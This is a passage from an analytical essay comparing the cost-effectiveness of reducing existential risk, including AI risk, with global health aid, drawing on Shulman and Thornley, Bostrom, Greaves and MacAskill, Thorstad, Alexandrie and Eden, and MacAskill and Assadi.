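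One commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a discussion of Jones's work, raised this point and added that people in the field often accuse one another of making the risk worse. On Jones's curve, more spending always lowers the risk, which excludes that possibility. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York doubts that safety spending can be separated from AI development at all, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. If they slow it down, their cost includes the delay of any medical or economic benefits.

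### Why passing the test does not mean beating health aid

At $400 billion for 181,500 American lives, Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $2.2 million per life, well below $7 million even after discounting. Counting lives worldwide, a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of losing 5 billion people saves 5 million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. That is cheap for a rich state, but about 18 times the roughly $4,500 that GiveWell's top charities need to save a life. With the preferred estimate of 0.5 points, the package costs $16,000 per life, still more than three times what those charities need.

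The government's test allows much more spending on extinction risk than the donor's. A government that counts only its 330 million citizens, and values each life at $7 million, should pay up to $231 billion per basis point of risk reduction before discounting. The donor, who compares extinction risk with health charities and counts everyone alive, should pay no more than about $3.7 billion before correcting for age and timing. A project that costs $50 billion per basis point therefore passes the government's test but fails the donor's.

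Malaria nets can fail the government's cost-benefit test, however well they work, if the analysis counts only what Americans would pay for their own safety. A $1 billion programme that saves 220,000 children in Africa would then be counted as having no benefits.

The $80,000 figure is probably too high in some respects, because it leaves out deaths from smaller disasters, economic damage from pandemics, and any deaths beyond 5 billion in a catastrophe. Some parts of the package may also cost far less per life saved than the package as a whole. If the $10 billion for AI produced half of the 0.1-point cut, it would save 2.5 million expected lives at $4,000 each, slightly less than the health charities' cost.

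Health charities also couldn't spend $40 billion a year and still save a life for every $4,500. They would have to save almost 9 million people a year, but only 4.9 million children under five die each year from all causes. A government spending that much would soon have to pay more for each life saved, so the comparison with health aid is most useful for deciding where to spend the next few billion dollars.

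### Whose willingness to pay should count

Shulman and Thornley count only Americans in their main calculation, who make up less than 4 percent of the expected lives saved. They see a case for including foreigners, and note that the Biden administration did so when it estimated the harm from carbon emissions. Valuing every life at $7 million would raise the package's discounted benefit from $646 billion to about $18 trillion.

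Using each country's own willingness to pay would give a smaller figure, because poor people can't pay as much for safety. Lashkari cites research in which a 1 percent rise in income raises the value of a statistical life by 0.5 to 1 percent. In a country with a fiftieth of American income, the Department of Transportation's $11.8 million would fall to between $240,000 and $1.7 million. This method can predict what a poor government would spend on its own citizens, but it is hard to defend as a guide to how much their lives matter, because it would favour saving one American over saving several people in a poor country.

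Counting only citizens also leads every country to spend too little. A project that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 points fails the American test but could pass for a group of countries that split the bill, though each would prefer the others to pay. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), a comment on Jones's chapter, the economist Judith Chevalier suggests that asteroid defence shows what governments do in practice. She estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion over ten years to halve a yearly risk of 2.4 in a million that an asteroid would devastate the country. This implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses.

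Chevalier's possible explanations are that countries free-ride, that the public struggles to judge very small probabilities, or that people truly consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Only the last would be a reason to lower the value that governments use. The first two would be reasons for a treaty and for better information, respectively. The estimate is also rough because Chevalier had to guess how much the spending reduced the risk.

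Future people can't pay for anything, so they enter the analysis only through the altruism of people alive now. Including that altruism risks double counting, because citizens who care about what others gain should also care about what others pay, and the two could cancel out. Shulman and Thornley answer that future generations won't pay for refuges built today, so they have no costs to subtract.

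Altruistic willingness to pay could also support near-term work. Citizens of rich countries care about children dying abroad too, and if they were as willing to give $5 a head for malaria medicine as for refuges, the same reasoning would justify spending it. At $4,500 per life, that $1.65 billion would save about 370,000 people a year.

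## How counting future generations changes the comparison

A government that follows cost-benefit rules counts future people only through what living citizens would pay for them, but a donor can count them directly. If she does, cutting extinction risk by one basis point protects everyone who would live later as well as the 8.2 billion people alive today. Her value rate, the number of healthy life-years she would give up for that reduction, then depends mostly on how many people would live later and how good their lives would be.

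### Bostrom's argument from the size of the future

Bostrom's case for putting existential risk first has five premises:

1. A typical human life has significant positive value, and two similar lives have twice the value of one.
2. The value of a life doesn't depend on when someone lives it, or on whether that person exists yet.
3. If humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, an enormous number of people could live.
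4. People today can lower the probability of such a catastrophe, at least slightly.
5. The value of doing so is the reduction in probability multiplied by the value the catastrophe would destroy.

Bostrom's lowest population figure for the third premise assumes that a billion people live on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁸ life-years, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. If humanity settled the part of the universe it can reach, there could be at least 10³⁴ life-years. If computers could run human minds, there could be 10⁵⁴ life-years, or 10⁵² lives.

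With the lowest figure, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶, or 100 million, lives in expectation. Cutting it by a basis point saves a trillion lives in expectation, or 100 trillion life-years, compared with the 3 million healthy life-years the donor earlier assumed she would give up for that reduction. At $100 per healthy life-year, she should now be willing to pay $10 quadrillion for it, far more than the world economy produces in a year.

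Using the largest figure makes the rate more extreme. Bostrom gives that figure a 1 percent chance of being right and considers reducing risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. Multiplying his inputs gives 10³⁰ lives, though he states a result of 10²⁰. Either number is more than any health programme could save. Some philosophers object to the fifth premise because they doubt that anyone should act on such tiny probabilities of huge value.

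*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) asked whether the size of the future is a reason to settle space quickly. It estimated that each second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years loses at most about 1 percent of the total. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible should therefore accept that delay in exchange for a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk.

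### What maxipok applies to

Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, applies only to actions people take out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole. It doesn't require a mother to stop paying for her son's education, or a debtor to fund biosecurity with money he owes. Bostrom wrote that there are clearly moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe, but that impartial altruism is too scarce to use on less effective projects.

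The rule also differs from maximin, which means choosing the option with the best worst case. Since nobody can reduce existential risk to zero, the worst case under every option is extinction. Bostrom points out that maximin therefore implies everyone should enjoy the present as if extinction were imminent.

### A more cautious version

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) make the argument with numbers much smaller than 10⁵² lives. They defend the view that effects on the far future, roughly everything more than a century away, matter most in today's most important decisions. They claim that when a society or a donor decides where to spend money, the best options overall are all close to the best for the far future, and that most of their benefits come then.

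Most actions have effects that fade or become impossible to predict. Greaves and MacAskill argue that extinction is different because it is permanent, while humanity may last a very long time if it survives. A small change in the chance of extinction therefore has lasting expected effects.

Their main estimate is 10²⁴ future lives. They consider this cautious, because even a 0.01 percent chance of settling the Milky Way would add 10³² expected lives. Their low estimate, 10¹⁸, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system. Their most restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, assumes 10 billion people per century on Earth for a million years. The table shows how many expected lives $100 would save or make possible under each estimate.

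| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Health systems that can stop pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bed nets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

With the restricted estimate, only the AI work beats bed nets, and it has the weakest evidence of the three. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion would prevent 1 percent of such catastrophes. That comes to $10 billion per basis point, thirty times the donor's estimate of $333 million. They concede that there is no hard quantitative evidence for this. They also aren't sure their conclusion would hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the long term.

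### Thorstad's simple model

Both arguments multiply a reduction in risk by the number of people who might live if humanity survives. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that surviving this century doesn't secure those lives, because humanity could still die out in the next one. In *High risk, low reward*, he accepts for the sake of argument that we should use expected value and that future people matter as much as present people, then tests what follows if the risk stays high. He uses a model that he credits to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022).

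Suppose every century that humanity completes has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of completing this century is 1 − r, the chance of completing the next one too is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the world is then:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

Multiplying the series by 1 − r gives the same series without its first term. Subtracting this from the original leaves v(1 − r), which equals r times the sum, so the sum is v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20 percent per century the world is worth four centuries, and at 0.1 percent it is worth 999.

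Now suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. Humanity's chance of completing this century rises by f × r. Completing it secures this century's value plus the expected value of everything after it, v + v(1 − r) ÷ r, which simplifies to v ÷ r. The gain is therefore:

f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

Removing all of this century's risk is thus worth exactly one century, however high the risk was. A higher r means more risk to remove but a shorter expected future to gain, and the two effects cancel.

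They don't cancel for a funder who buys basis points. A basis point is a fixed cut of 0.0001, so its value is 0.0001 × v ÷ r. This value falls as r rises, because someone who saves humanity from a catastrophe in a very dangerous world has probably postponed its extinction by only a few centuries. The next table assumes a constant population of 8.2 billion, all in good health, so v is 820 billion healthy life-years.

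| Risk in every century | Value of one basis point | In healthy life-years | Highest price at $100 per healthy life-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05% of a century | 410 million | $41 billion |
| 1% | 1% of a century | 8.2 billion | $820 billion |
| 0.1% | 10% of a century | 82 billion | $8.2 trillion |

Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, and in the model the value is no longer astronomical when the risk is 20 percent. Reducing the risk by one basis point is then worth 410 million healthy life-years, compared with Bostrom's 100 trillion. This is awkward for people who argue that the work is urgent because the risk is high, as Ord does with his estimate of one in six.

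But 410 million life-years is still about fifteen times the 27 million that people alive today would lose, before correcting for timing. At $333 million per basis point of risk reduction, the donor should fund AI research even in Thorstad's most pessimistic case. At $125 billion, the lowest price implied by Millett and Snyder-Beattie's health-system estimates, she should fund the work if the risk is 1 percent per century but not if it is 20 percent. Thorstad allows that risk reduction could be quite valuable at current levels of spending.

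Longer-lasting interventions help less than one might expect. An institution founded today that cut the risk in every century by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, would be worth only five-ninths of a century, while one that cut it by nine-tenths, to 2 percent, would be worth 45 centuries.

### If later centuries are better or larger

In the model so far, a century in the distant future is worth no more than this one. But later centuries could have more people, or people with longer and better lives. Thorstad considers a case where value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, and cases where it grows with the square or the cube of the number of centuries. Cubic growth would fit a civilisation that spread through space in all directions at a constant speed.

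His formulas give these values for a basis point, in multiples of the present century:

| Growth in value | 20% risk per century | 1% risk per century | 0.1% risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.0025 | 1 | 100 |
| Quadratic | 0.02 | 199 | 200,000 |
| Cubic | 0.3 | 59,000 | 600 million |

If each century is more valuable than the last, reducing existential risk can again have astronomical value, but only if the risk is low enough for humanity to reach the later, more valuable centuries. At a risk of 20 percent per century, even with cubic growth in value, cutting this century's risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) is worth less than a third of the value of the present century.

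Exponential growth would have a larger effect. At a risk of 20 percent, the sum becomes infinite if each century is at least 25 percent more valuable than the last, which takes growth of only 0.22 percent a year. Thorstad considers endless growth of this kind implausible. At 2.1 percent growth a year, income per person would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries, and he adds that a person a million times richer isn't a million times better off. These are good reasons to reject endless growth, but growth for a few centuries would still raise the values in the first column.

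### The time of perils

A donor can believe that the risk is high today and still expect a long future if she thinks the danger will pass. The time of perils hypothesis, a name that comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, holds that existential risk will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and s in every century after that. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth:

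f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s) ÷ s

The first term is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which never exceeds one century. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe world. If the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent per century after that, reducing this century's risk by one basis point adds 0.0001 to the chance of surviving it. Humanity then has an 80 percent chance of surviving the next century and reaching a future worth 999 centuries. The reduction is therefore worth about 8 percent of a century, 160 times what it would be worth if the risk stayed at 20 percent.

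| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% of a century | 0.18% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 1.4% | 0.05% |
| 0.01% | 80% | 13% | 0.05% |

The argument from future generations requires the dangerous period to be short. Thorstad gives the example of a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense for her to spend heavily on staying alive, but if it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die anyway and should try to enjoy the time she has.

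Pessimists usually say existential risk is high because new technologies are so destructive. Future technologies will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall needs to explain why.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds this too vague to support a drop in existential risk of several orders of magnitude. For example, a country with 5 percent of the world's people might ignore the other 95 percent when it decides how much to spend on safety. Perfect international unity would correct that, but it would make the stakes the country considers only twenty times larger.

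Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument is more detailed. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his growth model, risk rises at first and then falls towards zero. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis but doubts that it applies. The model makes consumption the source of risk, whereas pessimists mostly blame technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth could deflect one towards it. Finally, the model assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but pessimists deny that they do so now.

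Others expect settling space to make humanity safer, because a disaster on one planet would leave the others unharmed. That would help with asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural existential risk over the next century at about one in ten thousand. It would help much less against a hostile AI that could follow people to Mars. Settling other star systems might offer real protection because they are so far apart, but only after many millennia.

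Thorstad leaves out the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by giving a single authority the power to manage all other risks, saying the questions it raises are too difficult for one paper. The omission matters because people who attribute most of the present risk to AI are also the most likely to expect such an abrupt change. Greaves and MacAskill argue that whoever controlled such a system might keep power for as long as civilisation lasted. This could make the future very safe from extinction, but it could also preserve a terrible government.

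### Later risks and future populations

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies the same criticism to published estimates. Bostrom's lowest figure assumes that humanity lasts a billion years, or 10 million centuries. If existential risk were constant, it would have to stay below 2 in a million per century for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long. Ord's figure for this century is roughly 100,000 times higher. Thorstad therefore argues that a cut in risk that looks minuscule over the whole billion years would require an enormous cut in each century. Bostrom could reply that he was considering a cut in risk now, followed by a safe future, but that reply assumes a time of perils.

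Millett and Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity estimates also leave out extinction risks after this century. They calculated a cost of about 13 cents per life-year, assuming a 2 percent risk of extinction from engineered pathogens this century. Thorstad's formula raises that cost to $250 if the extinction risk from all causes is 20 percent in every century and the spending reduces only this century's risk from pathogens. If the pathogen risk is instead the one they derived from past attacks and wars, the cost rises from $18–$50 to $35,000–$100,000. The donor can buy a healthy life-year elsewhere for $100, so either correction reverses her choice.

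Thorstad's third charge is that Bostrom and Greaves and MacAskill base their estimates on how many people Earth or other planets could support, rather than how many are likely to be born. Birth rates in most rich countries have fallen below the level that keeps a population steady, and demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which, if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Reducing extinction risk by one basis point would then save 2 to 3 million future lives in expectation, in addition to 820,000 of the people alive today. At $4,500 per life, those future lives would add $9 billion to $13.5 billion to what the donor should pay, far less than the quadrillions that Bostrom's estimate implies.

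The comparison also depends on how fast the population grows in space. Thorstad discusses a model by Christian Tarsney in which humanity begins to settle the stars in a thousand years and expands at a tenth of the speed of light. Tarsney compares spending $1 million to buy 10,000 healthy life-years now with spending the same amount to slightly raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years. The second does more good if extinction risk stays below about 1.3 percent per century. If settlers instead take a thousand years to fill each new planet before moving on, the risk has to stay below about 0.15 percent.

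However, a forecast of births over thousands of years is weak evidence, and the donor needs the average over all the possibilities. If she assigns a 99 percent chance to 30 billion future people and a 1 percent chance to Greaves and MacAskill's 10¹⁴, the expected number is about a trillion, nearly all of it from the unlikely scenario. Thorstad is right that an upper limit isn't a forecast, but low fertility today doesn't make the expected number small unless large populations are very improbable.

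### Replies to Thorstad

Mathers asked in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (May 2025) whether any leading organisation or longtermist had given Thorstad an official or semi-official response. Ryan Greenblatt replied that low fertility can't last for ever, because groups that have more children will make up a growing share of the population. Thorstad had already objected that birth rates are falling in those groups too, and that children don't always share their parents' views about family size. Greenblatt also noted that many people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and that nobody is clearly organised to stop them. We could learn little about such a population from fertility trends.

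Another commenter, Trammell, argued that Greaves and MacAskill's asteroid example had already answered another of Thorstad's papers, *The Scope of Longtermism*, though Trammell was not defending longtermism itself. That paper claims that far-future effects dominate in relatively few decisions. If the example is right, a donor always has at least one way to give a dollar that does more good in the far future than the best health charity does in the near term. A critic replied that if AI may soon destroy humanity, finding asteroids protects the world for only a few decades. This reply repeats Thorstad's point about later risks and applies to people who are very worried about AI.

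The economist Nicholas Stern's constant risk of 0.1 percent a year comes to nearly 10 percent per century. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests that this figure may be at least ten times too high. If the donor finds 0.1 and 0.01 percent a year equally credible, she should average the futures they imply, about 1,000 and 10,000 years, and expect 5,500 years, most of which comes from the lower risk. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán extends the model to risks that change over time and interventions whose effects last for different periods.

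Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that even if humanity can't escape extinction, it might create immense value first, because very advanced technology could produce a great deal of welfare in a short time. This argument depends on extremely fast growth, and the table above shows why the growth would have to come early.

The sharpest dispute is about how probable the time of perils has to be for the expected stakes to be high. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argued that Thorstad can't dismiss it by showing that the arguments for it are inconclusive, because even a 1 percent chance of very high stakes makes the expected stakes high. If the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and one in a million per century after that, reducing this century's risk by one basis point is worth 80 centuries. If the donor gives this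 scenario a 1 percent chance and otherwise accepts the simple model's constant risk, the same reduction is worth about 0.8 of a century, which is 1,600 times its value in the simple model.

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, answered that giving the time of perils scenario a 1 percent probability requires an argument. The scenario combines several strong claims: the risk is very high now, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude, and it will stay low for perhaps a million years or more. He argued that someone could just as easily invent a future in which a dictator named Carol tortures everyone. Yetter-Chappell replied that he had been explaining how expected value works, not trying to persuade people who think the hypothesis has a negligible chance, and that the time of perils is far more credible than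 the Carol scenario.

Yetter-Chappell is right that "inconclusive" is no reason to use a probability of zero. But the result depends on how quickly the donor's confidence in the scenario falls as the scenario becomes safer. If the later risk is 0.1 percent instead of one in a million, a 1 percent chance of the scenario raises the value of a basis point by a factor of only 2.6. If the later risk is one in a million but she gives that scenario a one-in-10-million chance, it adds less than 2 percent to the value.

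Thorstad also warns against using the same defence repeatedly. A donor might give each of six independent claims that the argument needs a 1 percent chance of being true. The chance that all six are true is then one in a trillion, and with Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives, reducing the risk by a basis point would save one life in expectation. With Bostrom's larger figures, the expected value could remain large after many more such reductions, so much of the dispute is about whether those figures deserve any weight.

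### Moral views that lower or reverse the rate

A donor can also reject Bostrom's moral premises. If she holds a person-affecting view that counts only people alive now, her estimate returns to the 27 million life-years per basis point. Bostrom accepted in 2003 that existential risk would then be a very important concern, comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, but not a dominating one.

Bostrom noted that some people alive now might live long enough to benefit from technology that stops ageing, and he thought it overconfident to put the chance below about 1 percent. If everyone alive had a 1 percent chance of another billion years, each of them would lose 10 million expected years in an extinction, instead of the 40 he otherwise assumed. Reducing extinction risk by a basis point would then be worth 250,000 times as much. This holds only if the billionth year is about as good as the first,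 which Bostrom left open. A donor who accepted this argument would also care about how quickly technology advances, because many people alive today would die of old age while they waited for safer technology.

Discounting has a similar effect. If the donor counts each year's welfare 1 percent less than the previous year's, an endless series of equal years is worth only 100 times the first year, and a basis point is worth at most 82 million healthy life-years. At 0.1 percent the limit is 820 million, and at 5 percent it is 16 million. Many philosophers reject such discounting because when someone is born seems irrelevant to how much her suffering matters. Thorstad notes that a high risk of extinction makes discounting less necessary. A constant risk of 20 percent per century reduces the expected value of later years about as much as a discount rate of 0.22 percent a year, without treating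 anyone as less important.

The rate can also become negative if future lives are bad enough on average. Greaves and MacAskill assume that future lives will on average be well worth living. Greaves and Tarsney make a similar assumption in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, but cite several writers who disagree, including David Benatar. Suppose a healthy year counts as 1, a year neither good nor bad as 0, and a year of suffering as less than 0. With a constant risk of 20 percent, reducing risk by a basis point protects 27 million life-years for people alive now and makes possible 328 million in later centuries. If the later years averaged −0.1, they would contribute about −33 million, and preventing extinction would do slightly more harm than good.

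The larger the future, the more it matters whether life in it is good or bad on average. With Bostrom's 100 trillion life-years, an average value less than a millionth below zero would outweigh everything people alive today stand to lose. Anyone who uses a huge future to justify spending on extinction risk therefore has to be confident that it will be good on balance.

Some people also think that creating a happy person is no benefit but creating a miserable one is a harm, so they count only the bad lives in the future. If 1 percent of the 328 million later life-years were each as bad as ten healthy years are good, the total would again be about −33 million. A donor with this view could accept all of Bostrom's population figures and still refuse to pay to prevent extinction.

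She could still value other work on existential risk. Preventing a permanent dictatorship that keeps billions of people in misery is worth more to her the longer she expects humanity to last. Her exchange rate would therefore be positive for reducing the risk of such a dictatorship by a basis point, even though it would be negative for the same reduction in extinction risk.

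## Whether other work also changes the far future

A large future favours extinction prevention over health aid only if health aid does little to change that future. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, accepted Bostrom's case for protecting humanity's long-term potential but denied that it supports only work on existential risk, because many other actions might affect that potential too. A child who survives malaria may have descendants for as long as humanity lasts, and a country that escapes poverty may govern itself differently for centuries.

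### Lives saved today and the size of later generations

Parfit assumed that the survivors of a terrible war would rebuild. Alexandrie and Eden test this by asking how many children the survivors would have, and find that this number depends on what limits population.

In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the size of the population. After a disaster, each survivor has more land, grows richer and has more children, until the population returns to its old size. In a second model, social norms determine family size. If half of humanity died, the survivors would keep having as many children as their culture considers ideal, and the population would remain half as large as it would have been without the disaster.

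Economists mostly use a third model, named after Robert Barro and Gary Becker, in which parents weigh children against their own consumption and working time. A disaster that kills workers raises wages, as the Black Death seems to have done in Europe. Higher wages make children more affordable, but they also mean parents lose more pay when they take time off work. With standard inputs, Alexandrie and Eden find that the second effect is stronger after large disasters. In the model, a disaster that kills more than about 13 percent of humanity eventually shrinks the population by an even larger percentage.

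To compare causes, they assume that governments care mainly about the present generation and divide their spending so that the last dollar spent on each danger saves the same number of present lives. Suppose the last $1 million saves 100 expected lives, whether it is spent on preventing extinction or a disaster that kills half of humanity. The second disaster kills half as many people, so the money must lower its probability by twice as much. If the population would never recover, the two uses of $1 million protect the same expected share of the future.

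| Model | Long-run population after half of humanity dies | Far-future value of a dollar spent preventing this, relative to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Malthusian | Recovers | Close to 0 |
| Social norms | Stays 50% lower | 1 |
| Barro-Becker | More than 50% lower | More than 1 |

The assumption about governments is doubtful. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments spend too little on catastrophes even for the sake of people alive now. If governments neglect extinction more than other disasters, a dollar spent on preventing extinction does better than the table shows.

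A disaster's long-run effect on population also depends on how much it damages buildings and machines. A nuclear war that killed half the population and destroyed half the capital would leave each survivor with as much capital as before. Wages would stay the same, so in the Barro-Becker model family size would too, and the population would remain 50 percent smaller. A pandemic that killed as many people but left the factories standing could have a larger or smaller long-run effect.

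The same logic applies in reverse to aid. Alexandrie and Eden imagine a donor who saves a life with bed nets for $5,000 and also adds one person's share of the world's capital, so that the extra person doesn't reduce the amount of capital per person. World income is about $12,000 per person, and about a third of that, $4,000, goes to the owners of capital. If capital must earn 10 percent a year to cover interest and wear, each person's share is worth $40,000. Saving the life and adding the capital therefore costs $45,000 and permanently enlarges humanity by one part in 8 billion.

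If the future contains 10²⁴ lives, which is Greaves and MacAskill's figure, $100 spent this way adds about 275 billion lives, over 1,000 times their estimate for biosecurity. Alexandrie and Eden don't compare it with AI safety, where Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $100 adds a trillion lives, nearly four times as many.

The comparison can also be made without guessing the size of the future. Removing one basis point of extinction risk protects a ten-thousandth of the future. The package achieves the same increase by saving 800,000 people at $45,000 each, for $36 billion. It is therefore more cost-effective than extinction prevention only if removing a basis point of risk costs more than $36 billion. If social norms alone determine family size, the donor doesn't need to add capital, and her break-even price falls to about $3.7 billion. This is the same price as when she counted only people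 alive now, before correcting for age and timing, because counting later generations multiplies both benefits equally.

Alexandrie and Eden present the calculation as an illustration. It requires the Barro-Becker model to hold indefinitely, although future technology could transform how people reproduce. It also requires that the extra capital come from money someone would otherwise have spent on consumption, and that its returns go to the people whose lives the nets saved.

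If humanity eventually fills all the space assumed in very large estimates of the future population, such as 10²⁴, resources will limit its numbers, as in the Malthusian model. Saving a child today will then not increase the final population.

Suppose, as before, that the donor gives a 99 percent chance to 30 billion future people and a 1 percent chance to 10¹⁴. Suppose also that saved lives enlarge later generations only in the smaller future. Saving a child then adds about 3.6 future people in expectation, while a basis point of risk reduction adds about 103 million. At $4,500 per child, the donor's break-even price for a basis point rises from $3.7 billion to about $100 billion. Alexandrie and Eden acknowledge that their challenge is weaker if resources will limit a very large population, and stronger if birth rates stay low or extinction risk stays high.

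Even in a Malthusian world, some other work would have permanent effects, such as preventing the destruction of farmland when the amount of farmland limits the population. Settling space sooner would also help, but far less than preventing extinction, as Bostrom's estimate of the losses from delay implied.

### Improving a future that humanity survives to see

Aid might also change how good later lives are. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, split the value of any action into two parts:

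change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × V₀ + P₁ × (V₁ − V₀)

P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and V is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript 1 means that someone takes the action, and 0 means that they waste the money instead. The first term is the action's existential impact. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if humanity survives.

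In the main example, advanced bioweapons would let a small terrorist group kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero. But it would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5 percent less valuable.

If the future without this government is worth 1, refusing it gives an expected value of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and accepting it gives 1 × 0.95 = 0.95. The existential impact of accepting it is +0.01, the trajectory impact is −0.05, and the total is −0.04. Under Maxipok, accepting the government is still the right choice, because a 5 percent loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

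The government would be worth accepting if it removed a risk above 5 percent, or if it permanently ended a risk that would otherwise recur every century. With a 1 percent risk in each of the next 1,000 centuries, humanity would survive an average of about 99 of them. A government that permanently removed the risk would secure all 1,000, which would be worth as much as 950 centuries without the 5 percent loss.

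Bostrom's defence of maxipok is that likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. He suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible path over time. If so, an action that makes a surviving civilisation slightly better at the start changes little in the end, and almost all the value lies in avoiding the bad group. MacAskill and Assadi call this premise Dichotomy. They consider three arguments for it:

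- Surviving societies may converge on what is morally best. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid finding out.
- Value may have an upper limit low enough for most surviving societies to nearly reach it. But badness seems to have no matching limit, so futures could still range from good to terrible. Preventing extinction might then even be harmful on average.
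- The best uses of resources may be thousands of times better than typical ones, so any society that misses them achieves almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next, but people's perception of light and sound grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus.

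They add that even if the third claim is true, different groups could divide up space. One group might use its share well while another wasted its own, so the total value would depend on how much space each controlled. They also argue that someone unsure whether futures are dichotomous should usually expect a spread of outcomes.

Work that doesn't prevent extinction can change the far future only if its effects last. MacAskill and Assadi think that some values or institutions becoming permanent this century is at least as likely as extinction. An advanced AI system could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking the copies against the original. Settlers might also hold their star systems for ever, because the distances make attack difficult.

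Two commenters on *Against Maxipok*, a summary posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, were unconvinced. One objected that a rule of thumb needs only to give good advice more often than the alternatives. He or she also suspected that most permanent changes for the worse would destroy over 90 percent of the future's value, which would make them existential catastrophes. The other argued that if a vast number of groups divided up space, their differences would average out and the total value would be hard to influence, and also doubted that an AI system's values would stay fixed as it learned about the world.

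The world-government case shows that following maxipok can lead to bad choices, but Bostrom never claimed that the rule had no exceptions. How often such exceptions arise depends on how common moderate, permanent changes are, and nobody has yet seen one of the kind MacAskill and Assadi describe.

Their argument also gives little support for funding malaria nets. If humanity will probably survive, making the surviving future 0.01 percent better is worth nearly as much as reducing extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points. To improve that future, they propose projects such as spreading control of advanced AI among several countries and settling the legal rights of digital minds. Aid to poor people would compete with these projects only if it also influenced which institutions become permanent.

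### Whether poverty reduction lowers later risk

Poverty reduction could make a later catastrophe less likely. Educated people can contribute to science and government, stable countries may be less likely to start wars, and families with secure incomes can give more attention to distant dangers. But it could also make a catastrophe more likely, because countries burn more fuel at first as they get richer, and more people gain the skills to build dangerous technology. Wealth also doesn't guarantee good judgment, as the American response to Covid-19 showed.

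The donor estimated that $100 million of AI safety research would remove 0.3 basis points of existential risk. If health aid lowered risk as cheaply, the roughly $39 billion given in 2025 would have removed about 117 basis points, more than a third of the 3 percent AI risk she assumed. That seems far too much for an indirect effect. It would also be a surprising coincidence if the charity that saved children most cheaply were also the cheapest way to prevent extinction.

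Economic growth is the most carefully studied way that prosperity could make the world safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress usually lowers the total risk, even if it raises the risk in the next few years. They reason that if dangerous technologies already exist and progress stops, the chance of catastrophe per year (the hazard rate) never falls to zero, and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. If progress would eventually make the world safe, faster progress means fewer years in danger.

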